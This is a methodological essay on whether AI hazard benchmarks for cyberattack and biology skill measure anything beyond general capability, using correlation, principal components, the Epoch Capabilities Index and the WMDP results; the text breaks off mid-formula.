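# Do AI Hazard Tests Measure More Than General Capability?

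## Why a rising hazard score has two explanations

A hazard test is a benchmark for skills or knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or working with dangerous pathogens. AI developers, government institutes and private evaluators run hazard tests on new models, and the results influence which safeguards a model gets and who may use it. The results are hard to interpret because newer models score higher on nearly every test. When a hazard score goes up, the model may have gained the dangerous skill in particular, or it may have improved in general capability, which is whatever makes a model do well or badly across many unrelated tests.

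For example, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model's scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and from 55.9% to 88.0% on SRE-Bench, where it has to work out what a program does without seeing the source code. OpenAI concluded that the new model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

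Over the same step, though, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, went from 37.3% to 57.9%, and its science counterpart from 22.4% to 64.6%. Other scores hardly moved. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, but it had little room to rise further. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, went from 60.9 to 61.2. An evaluator who used that index to measure general capability would conclude that cyber skill had risen sharply with almost no general gain, while one who used the Terminal-Bench scores would conclude that the model had improved broadly.

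Comparing the sizes of the gains does not settle which explanation is right either. The 21.5-point rise on ExploitBench and the 14.6-point rise on FrontierMath are on different scales, and scores on both tests are now at or near the maximum.

### A specific gain or a general one

The specific-gain explanation is that the model got better at the dangerous skill itself, perhaps because its developer trained it on security work. The general-gain explanation is that the model's general capability rose, which raised its hazard score too. Benchmark data make a general gain a serious possibility. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that a single dimension captured about 70% of the variation in chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks.

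Developers themselves sometimes endorse the general-gain explanation. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while the company's earlier Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

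A broad improvement could produce an abrupt jump in one skill. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. A steep jump is therefore weak evidence that the gain was specific to that skill.

A hazard score that rises faster than its past trend is also weak evidence of a hazard-specific gain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That trend is based only on cyber scores. If the model's general capability was also seven months ahead of its own trend, a general gain would account for the whole lead.

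The two explanations lead to different expectations. Suppose a rival company releases a model that matches GPT-6 Astra on general tests. If the gain is general, the new model should score about the same on ExploitBench, whatever its developer trained it on, and general scores should give a fair forecast of the hazard score. If the gain is specific, the new model could score much lower, or higher. A developer could also raise a model's cyber score by narrow training without changing its mathematics score, and could hold the cyber score down by leaving security material out of training, which should help much less if the gain is general.

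Both explanations probably apply to most real gains, so the practical question is how much of a hazard score general capability accounts for, and whether anything dependable remains. Hazard-specific signal means the stable differences between models on a hazard test that general capability does not account for. A model can be dangerous even if the test shows no such signal. During one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which are equally dangerous whichever explanation is right.

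### What hazard tests contain

Hazard tests differ a good deal in what they require of a model. Three common forms are these:

- **Knowledge quiz:** the model answers hard questions that have known answers, as in World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialized biological knowledge.
- **Laboratory troubleshooting test:** the model works out what is going wrong in practical laboratory work, as in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).
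- **Capture-the-flag cyber exercise:** the model finds and exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as in Cybench, which has 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio runs both of the biology tests. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored about 61% on the VCT, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

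Each form of hazard test requires some of the same skills as ordinary benchmarks. A quiz requires recall and careful reading, while a capture-the-flag exercise requires programming and the ability to keep a long task on track. Because of these shared skills, hazard scores will correlate to some extent with scores on general tests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, since they also try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. They call the thing a test is supposed to measure a construct, and they say a test has construct validity if it measures that construct.

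Theorists disagree about what it means for a test to "really measure" something. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, distinguishes three accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focused instead on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. For Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs, and a test is valid if its correlations fit that network.

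Freiesleben prefers the web for language models, and it suits hazard tests well because the evaluator has to state in advance which correlations to expect. Skill at cyberattack should correlate with skill at programming, so a cyber test that had no correlation with coding tests would be suspicious. The evaluator's worry is that a cyber test will correlate so closely with general tests that it adds no information beyond them.

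In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave psychologists a way to check such expectations by measuring several constructs with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Convergent validity is evidence that tests of the same thing agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely reproduce scores on tests of other things. For hazard tests, an evaluator might measure cyberattack skill and virology skill, each with a quiz and a practical task. Scores on the cyber quiz should correlate strongly with scores on the cyber task and less strongly with scores on the virology quiz, even though the two quizzes share a format.

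Agreement among hazard tests cannot by itself show whether a model has gained a specific skill or general capability, and GPT-6 Astra is another example. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, rose from 27% to 59%. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes another outside test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' cyber safeguards and ran them on a company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer model did better on the cyber tests, but it also scores higher on FrontierMath, a math benchmark that isn't meant to measure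 cyberattack skill.

An evaluator who checks only for convergence risks the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two measures capture different things because they have different names. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted version of Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. One example they found is BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong; the right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). But OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with other tests of its kind than with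 any of the capability groups they tried.

### Correlation, variance explained and residuals

Five invented models are enough to illustrate the basic statistics used in these checks. Suppose each model has a general capability score and a hazard test score.

| Model | General score | Hazard score | Predicted hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 33 | −3 |
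| C | 30 | 55 | 45 | +10 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 57 | −7 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 69 | +1 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here only C and D change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that cover similar material.

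The predicted scores come from a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the points. Here the line is predicted hazard score = 9 + 1.2 × general score. Variance explained is the share of the spread in hazard scores that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the five hazard scores from their average, 45, add up to 1,600. Their squared distances from the line add up to 160, so general capability explains 90% of the variance.

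Each model's residual is its actual score minus the score predicted from its general capability. Model C scored 10 points higher than predicted, and Model D scored 7 points lower. Even with 90% of the variance explained, C beat D by 5 points, although D was predicted to lead by 12.

Suppose a sixth model has a general score of 60. The line predicts a hazard score of 81. If the model scores 81, a general gain is enough to explain the record result. If it scores 95, a general gain leaves 14 points unexplained.

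### Three claims about a hazard test

People who say that a hazard test measures "more than general capability" may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them.

The weakest claim is that the test is distinct, meaning that it ranks models differently from general tests. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at only about 0.68 on average, so almost any test will rank models somewhat differently, and random error also changes the rankings.

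A stronger claim is that the difference would appear again if someone repeated the test. Epoch AI describes Cybench as having 40 tasks. If a model has an even chance of solving each task and tries each once, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so Model C's 10-point residual could easily be luck.

Even a perfectly stable residual would not establish the strongest claim, that the difference is evidence about harm. The residual might instead reflect the test's format or a model's habit of refusing certain questions. It might reflect earlier exposure to the answers, a worry that led OpenAI to build a version of ExploitBench from recent vulnerabilities. It might also reflect a real skill that covers only part of what an attacker needs. For example, Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models write exploits for known vulnerabilities,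 and Epoch AI was much less sure how far Mythos Preview had advanced at finding vulnerabilities.

SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT but lower on World-Class Biology and on a test of molecular biology. It concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct step up in biological capability. Showing that the new model gained in virology specifically would require evidence that three points is more than noise and that general capability does not predict the same pattern. Showing that it is more dangerous in that field would also require evidence from outside the test, especially since SecureBio's scores leave out the questions a model refused and so do not measure how much help a user would get with safeguards on.

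It makes sense to check distinctness first, then stability, then relevance to harm. If general capability already predicts every model's hazard score, there is no remaining difference to test for stability, and there is little point in interpreting a difference that vanishes on a second run. The checks also tend to take more work in that order. An evaluator can often check distinctness with public scores, while checking stability usually takes repeated runs, and checking relevance to harm takes evidence about what people can actually do with the model.

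## Choosing a measure of general capability

To check whether a hazard test is distinct from general tests, an evaluator needs a number for general capability, and the choice of number can decide the result. For GPT-6 Astra, the Artificial Analysis index and the Terminal-Bench scores would have led to opposite conclusions. The four usual candidates are the score on one reference test, the computing power used in training, the first principal component of a table of scores, and an index based on item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams.

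### One reference test, or training compute

The simplest measure is the score on a single well-known test, because anyone can look it up and there is no statistical model to fit. Ren and colleagues measured image classifiers this way, using only their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. A single test is a less complete measure for language models because they do more varied work, and the best models often score as high as the test allows within months or a few years.

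*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a single test misses. It compares how well different measures predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. An index built from 38 benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variance in (log) time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit is easy to get with so few points.

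Training compute has the advantage of sharing no format with a hazard test, whereas scores on two tests may correlate partly because both tests are multiple-choice. Where developers had not published a model's training compute, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

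Ren and colleagues could get a compute figure for 21 of their 26 chat models. That would be harder today, since Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. A more basic problem is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. An evaluator who controlled only for compute would therefore find that newer models beat their predicted scores on hazard tests, just as they would on a geography quiz. Compute is more useful as a second check alongside a benchmark-based measure, which is how Ren and colleagues used it.

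### The first principal component

Principal component analysis boils a table of scores down to a few weighted sums. The evaluator starts with one row per model and one column per general benchmark, then takes three steps:

1. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the rest.
2. Find the weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, one per benchmark and with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sums differ as much as possible between models. This set of weights is the first principal component.
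3. Project each model onto the component: capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ, where the *z*'s are the model's standardized scores.

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are about 0.71. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first benchmark and half a standard deviation above on the second scores 0.71 × (1 + 0.5), or about 1.1. Among the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, scores ran from −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so adding or removing a model changes the scores.

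The single dimension that Ren and colleagues found in chat models is this first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. In base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the first component accounted for 78.3%. If every pair of *n* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For their 12 benchmarks, the average correlation of 0.675 gives 70%, so the variance share is largely the average correlation in another form. When the correlations are unequal, using their average as *r* gives the smallest share the first component can have.

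The method's main practical weakness is that it needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Few models have been run on all the same benchmarks, so the evaluator has to drop models, drop benchmarks or guess the missing scores. The method also counts a five-point gain the same anywhere on a benchmark's scale, although the last five points before the ceiling may be much harder to gain than five in the middle.

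### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory deals with both problems. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a plain average assumes all items are equally difficult. Item response models let items differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. In the version by Ho and colleagues, the model is:

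expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the slope is 2 and the difficulty is 1. Raising capability from 1 to 1.5 lifts the expected score from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 lifts it only from 98% to 99%.

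Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, but the method works without filling in the missing ones. The researchers had to fix the scale by hand, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is Bayesian and gives every model except those two an interval as well as a score. The intervals therefore show uncertainty relative to those two models.

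The index has weaknesses that matter for hazard tests. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. It also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, these models' ECIs are too high, and the models will seem to underperform on any hazard test that their developers didn't tune for. An evaluator could easily mistake this shortfall for a lack of dangerous skill.

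### How dominant one dimension is

One dimension explains less of the variance in newer and more varied data than it did for Ren and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated it.

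The drop probably has several causes. Ren and colleagues used question-answering and text-completion tests, whereas Epoch AI's data also cover video, games and computer use. Ren and colleagues also included both tiny models and some of the strongest open models at the time, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. Epoch AI also filled the gaps in its table with estimates from similar entries, which could have raised or lowered the share.

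Half of the variance is still a lot for one component to explain. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a math test correlates nearly as strongly with a coding test as with another math test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of human cognitive tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. Krakauer found 90% for language models, but used only five benchmarks and 19 models, and the share was lower among later models.

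Epoch AI's second component was much weaker than the first, and its size was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks with tools, such as OSWorld, where a model operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The author had taken the component for a mix of skills until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the ECI's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images.

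"Claudiness" could easily be mistaken for hazard-specific signal. Capture-the-flag exercises require the same patient tool use as OSWorld, so Claude models may score higher on cyber tests than the first component predicts, even if they have no special skill in security.

### Why factor analyses disagree

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it models only the variance that tests share and excludes variance specific to each one. Researchers who have applied it to language models report between one and eight factors, so an evaluator who reads only one of these studies could be misled about the number.

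In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a strong general factor. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 591 models, as summarized in Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate abilities like those in theories of human intelligence, but couldn't get a statistical model of that kind to fit. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

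By contrast, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks.

I think these results conflict much less than they seem to.

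The tasks Burnell and colleagues analyzed had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance in their table. They divided that shared variance among three factors and allowed the factors to correlate. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. The three-factor model also fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as they acknowledge.

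The mix of tasks also affects which factors a study can find. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of plain next-word prediction, which formed the language-modeling factor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on that factor and higher on reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues used no such tests, so they could not have found a language-modeling factor.

Another cause is the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on a common rule that keeps any factor accounting for more variance than a single average test. That threshold is 2.3% of the variance with 44 tests but 10% with ten, so tables with more tests tend to yield more factors. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than those found in random data.

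The scale of the scores can also affect whether a single factor dominates. Kearns analyzed 19 reasoning tasks and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After a logit transformation, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. But transforming the scores without including size in the analysis produced almost the same split, so the transformation seems to account for most of the change. Controlling for size reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves a good deal of agreement that size doesn't explain.

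A dominant factor isn't necessarily a general one, either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance, a larger share than Ren and colleagues found in their capability tests. A high share shows that scores on the tests are correlated, but the evaluator has to look at what the tests cover to tell whether the factor is general.

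### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would explain why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that are good at everything and developers put in the work, so benchmark tables look much the same as in the "deep" world.

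In a deep world, general capability would predict the hazard scores of future models about as well as it predicts those of past ones. Residual scores would mostly reflect error or test format, and a developer could do little to keep a capable model weak at virology. In a contingent world, the correlation results from what developers have chosen to work on. A company that bought a lot of security training data could break it with one release. An evaluator who had stopped running cyber tests because the ECI predicted their results so well would miss the change.

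Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through long programming tasks by itself, and its models were not exceptional at advanced math. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though it notes that such training might still generalize widely. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit training for it is weak evidence against the contingent view. Writing exploits is close to ordinary programming, so the example is little help in judging whether models that improve at math also improve at virology.

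Krakauer traces a middle position to Thomson's 1916 theory of human intelligence. Tests may correlate because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. On this view, a hazard test should correlate most with the general tests whose skills it shares, and a developer could raise its score either by direct training or by improving those shared skills.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether its scores follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and found that the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the score on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. The results cover at most ten models, and nobody can be sure what was in the training data. Still, they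 suggest that general capability extends to some unfamiliar tasks and not to others, so an evaluator can't assume that it extends to a new hazard test.

### Rules for a fair measure

The measure should contain no hazard items, because otherwise the evaluator is partly correlating the hazard test with itself. If four general tests correlate with one another at 0.7 and a hazard test is unrelated to all of them, the average of all five standardized scores will still correlate with the hazard test at 0.27. Anyone who uses the ECI should check its current list of benchmarks, because the list keeps changing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven of Epoch AI's latest additions feed into the index. If the hazard test is on the list, the evaluator can refit the index without it, using the code that Ho and colleagues published.

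Tests that nearly duplicate the hazard test are harder to spot than exact duplicates. Ren and colleagues' measure includes MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, a quiz on 57 subjects that include biology and medicine. Using this measure to assess a biology hazard quiz would count some of the relevant knowledge as general capability, which would hide part of what the quiz measures. Dropping the biology and medicine questions and recomputing the measure fixes this.

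An evaluator can also remove too many tests from the general capability measure. Cyber tests require programming, so if the measure included no programming tests, ordinary coding skill would be mistaken for hazard-specific ability. A reasonable rule is to keep general programming tests and remove any that involve finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. When it is unclear whether a test belongs, it is best to compute the measure with and without it and report both results.

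The models also need enough tests in common. If one group of models had taken only tests 1 to 3 and another group only tests 4 to 6, the ECI's formula could not place the two groups on one scale, because adding ten points to the capability of every model in the second group and the difficulty of every test they took would fit the data equally well. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model, but this doesn't guarantee that different groups have taken the same tests, so the evaluator should check for shared tests as well.

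Saturated tests add little, since strong models all score about the same on them. For its single-field indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks, and the same range is a sensible filter for a general measure. Including similar tests can also give one skill too much weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight in their index. An index made of five math tests and one coding test would mostly measure math ability.

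### What a narrow measure leaves out

The most serious mistake is probably a measure that covers too few kinds of skill. Suppose that a cyber test depends 40% on knowledge and 60% on agentic skill, the ability to carry out long tasks with tools, and on nothing specific to security. Four invented models take it:

| Model | Knowledge quizzes | Agentic tests | Cyber test | Residual, quizzes only | Residual, both kinds |
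|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 30 | 42 | −9 | −0.2 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | +9 | +1.7 |
| R | 80 | 50 | 62 | −9 | −1.7 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 80 | +9 | +0.2 |

If the evaluator measures general capability with quizzes alone, models Q and S each score nine points above prediction on the cyber test. This looks like hazard-specific signal, and it would probably appear again in a second run, because agentic skill is a stable property of a model. If the evaluator instead uses the average of the quiz and agentic scores, no model's score differs from its prediction by more than two points.

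All 12 benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' measure are quizzes or other short text tasks, so an evaluator who used it today for a cyber test would run into this problem. Conversely, if the measure consisted mostly of agentic coding tests, a model with unusually broad knowledge would seem to be specially good at virology quizzes.

Averaging helps only if the mix of skills in the measure is close to the mix in the hazard test. An alternative is to use a separate index for each field, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes. These indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit but estimate each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on math as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point gap understates the model's strength in math because the math benchmarks also count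 toward the general index.

A multi-axis version of the ECI goes further. It replaces the single capability with several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability:

expected score = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + … − *d*)

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model can then be strong in knowledge and weak in agentic work, and the evaluator can predict its hazard score from both. But six scores are little data for estimating a model's four abilities, and quite different sets of axes may fit equally well unless the modeler adds assumptions, for example that a new release is usually better than its predecessor. With a small panel, the data can probably support no more than two measures, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of agentic skill.

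## Correlating hazard scores with general capability

Once an evaluator has a capability measure, the simplest way to check whether a hazard test is distinct is to correlate the two scores across a model panel, meaning the set of models in the comparison. This takes four steps:

1. Run every model on the hazard test under the same conditions, and get its general capability score.
2. Set the direction of the hazard score so that a higher number means more dangerous skill, and decide how to count refusals.
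3. Rank the models on both scores and compute the rank correlation. Ranks are safer than raw scores because scores bunch up near a test's ceiling, which bends any straight-line relationship.
4. Put an interval around the correlation, and compare it with the correlations of ordinary capability tests.

A standard way to calculate the 95% interval is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both results back to correlations. For a rank correlation from *n* models, the standard error of *z* is about √((1 + *r*²/2)/(*n* − 3)). The five invented models in the earlier example had a rank correlation of 0.9, which gives an interval from about −0.17 to almost 1. With 26 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.76 to 0.96.

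This formula treats the models as independent, but models from one family share training data and methods. Desai and colleagues therefore repeatedly sampled whole families at random with replacement, recomputed the correlation for each sample, and used the spread of the results as the interval.

A small set of models can produce a strong correlation by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on several safety benchmarks for AI agents, including AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognized as harmless. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models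 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The evaluator should also choose the scoring rule in advance. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with R-Judge scores that weighted harmless and unsafe records equally, but at only 0.16 with scores on the harmless records alone.

### The results for WMDP

Ren and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind. One of the tests they examined was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They studied 26 open-weight chat models from eight developers and, separately, 27 base models. They correlated each model's WMDP score with its capability score and, where available, with its estimated training compute.

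The correlations in the paper are negative because the researchers scored WMDP as a safety test, on which more correct answers meant a lower score. With the signs reversed, they are:

| Part of WMDP | Capability score, chat models | Training compute, chat models | Capability score, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.884 |

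For the whole quiz, the correlation with the capability score was 0.886 among chat models and 0.906 among base models.

Among the chat models, the formula above gives intervals of about 0.70 to 0.95 for biology and 0.58 to 0.92 for chemistry, so the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since eight of the 26 models are versions of Qwen-1.5.

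WMDP overlaps in format and subject matter with some of the benchmarks behind the capability score, which could have raised the correlation. The compute column helps to rule out this explanation, because training compute predicted the biology scores at least as well as the capability score did.

### What counts as a high correlation

A correlation of 0.875 is hard to judge without knowing how closely ordinary tests correlate. These are the most useful standards:

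| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT | 0.815 |
| Pairs of capability benchmarks, Ren and colleagues | mean 0.675 |
| Pairs in different categories, Epoch AI | median 0.68 |
| Pairs in the same category, Epoch AI | median 0.79 |
| One benchmark and the capability score, Ren and colleagues, chat models | 0.615 to 0.897 |
| One benchmark and the ECI, Epoch AI | median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96 |

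The first four rows compare one test with another. WMDP's correlation with the capability score can more easily exceed these correlations, because combining 12 benchmarks into one score averages out much of their random error and raises the score's correlation with almost any test. The last two rows are a closer comparison. Among chat models, WMDP as a whole correlated more strongly with the capability score than nine of the 12 benchmarks in that score did.

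This comparison is slightly unfair to WMDP, because each of the 12 benchmarks is part of the score, which raises its correlation. Two tests that are not part of the score, GPQA and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages), correlated with it at 0.777 and 0.888 respectively. By all these standards, WMDP looks like another capability test, at least for the models in this panel.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but that threshold is a convention. A hazard test with a correlation of 0.60 would be less closely tied to general capability than most benchmarks, but far from independent of it.

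### Why Ren and colleagues call WMDP "not prone to safetywashing"

The paper concludes that tests of weapons-related capability are generally "not prone to safetywashing", where safetywashing means presenting capability gains as safety gains. This is consistent with these numbers. A more capable model gets more WMDP questions right and therefore gets a worse safety score, so its developer cannot advertise the result as progress on safety.

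The sign of the correlation matters when judging whether a developer could raise a test score simply by training a larger model. This was possible with ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, which correlated with capability at +0.822. WMDP's correlation was similar in size but negative. When judging whether a test measures something distinct from capability, only the size of the correlation matters, because a test that ranks models in exactly the reverse order of capability adds no more information than one that ranks them in the same order.

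*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) separates "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to improve, from "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Diagnostic benchmarks were not the focus of its analysis, but a developer who uses a hazard test to decide on safeguards is using it as a diagnostic.

Inverted scores are especially confusing when researchers combine them with other measures. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a biology safety score that averages four numbers: two refusal rates and the inverted accuracy on two tests of hazardous knowledge, one of them the biology part of WMDP. It reports that the most capable models often have lower safety scores. But if a model's refusal rates stay at 80% while its accuracy on both knowledge tests rises from 40% to 80%,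 its safety score falls from 70% to 50%. Anyone checking distinctness should correlate the knowledge scores and the refusal rates with capability separately.

### Correcting for measurement error

Random error makes a correlation look weaker than the relationship between the abilities behind the scores. If the evaluator knows the reliability of each score, meaning the share of its variance that is not measurement error, a formula that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 corrects for this:

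corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of hazard score × reliability of capability score)

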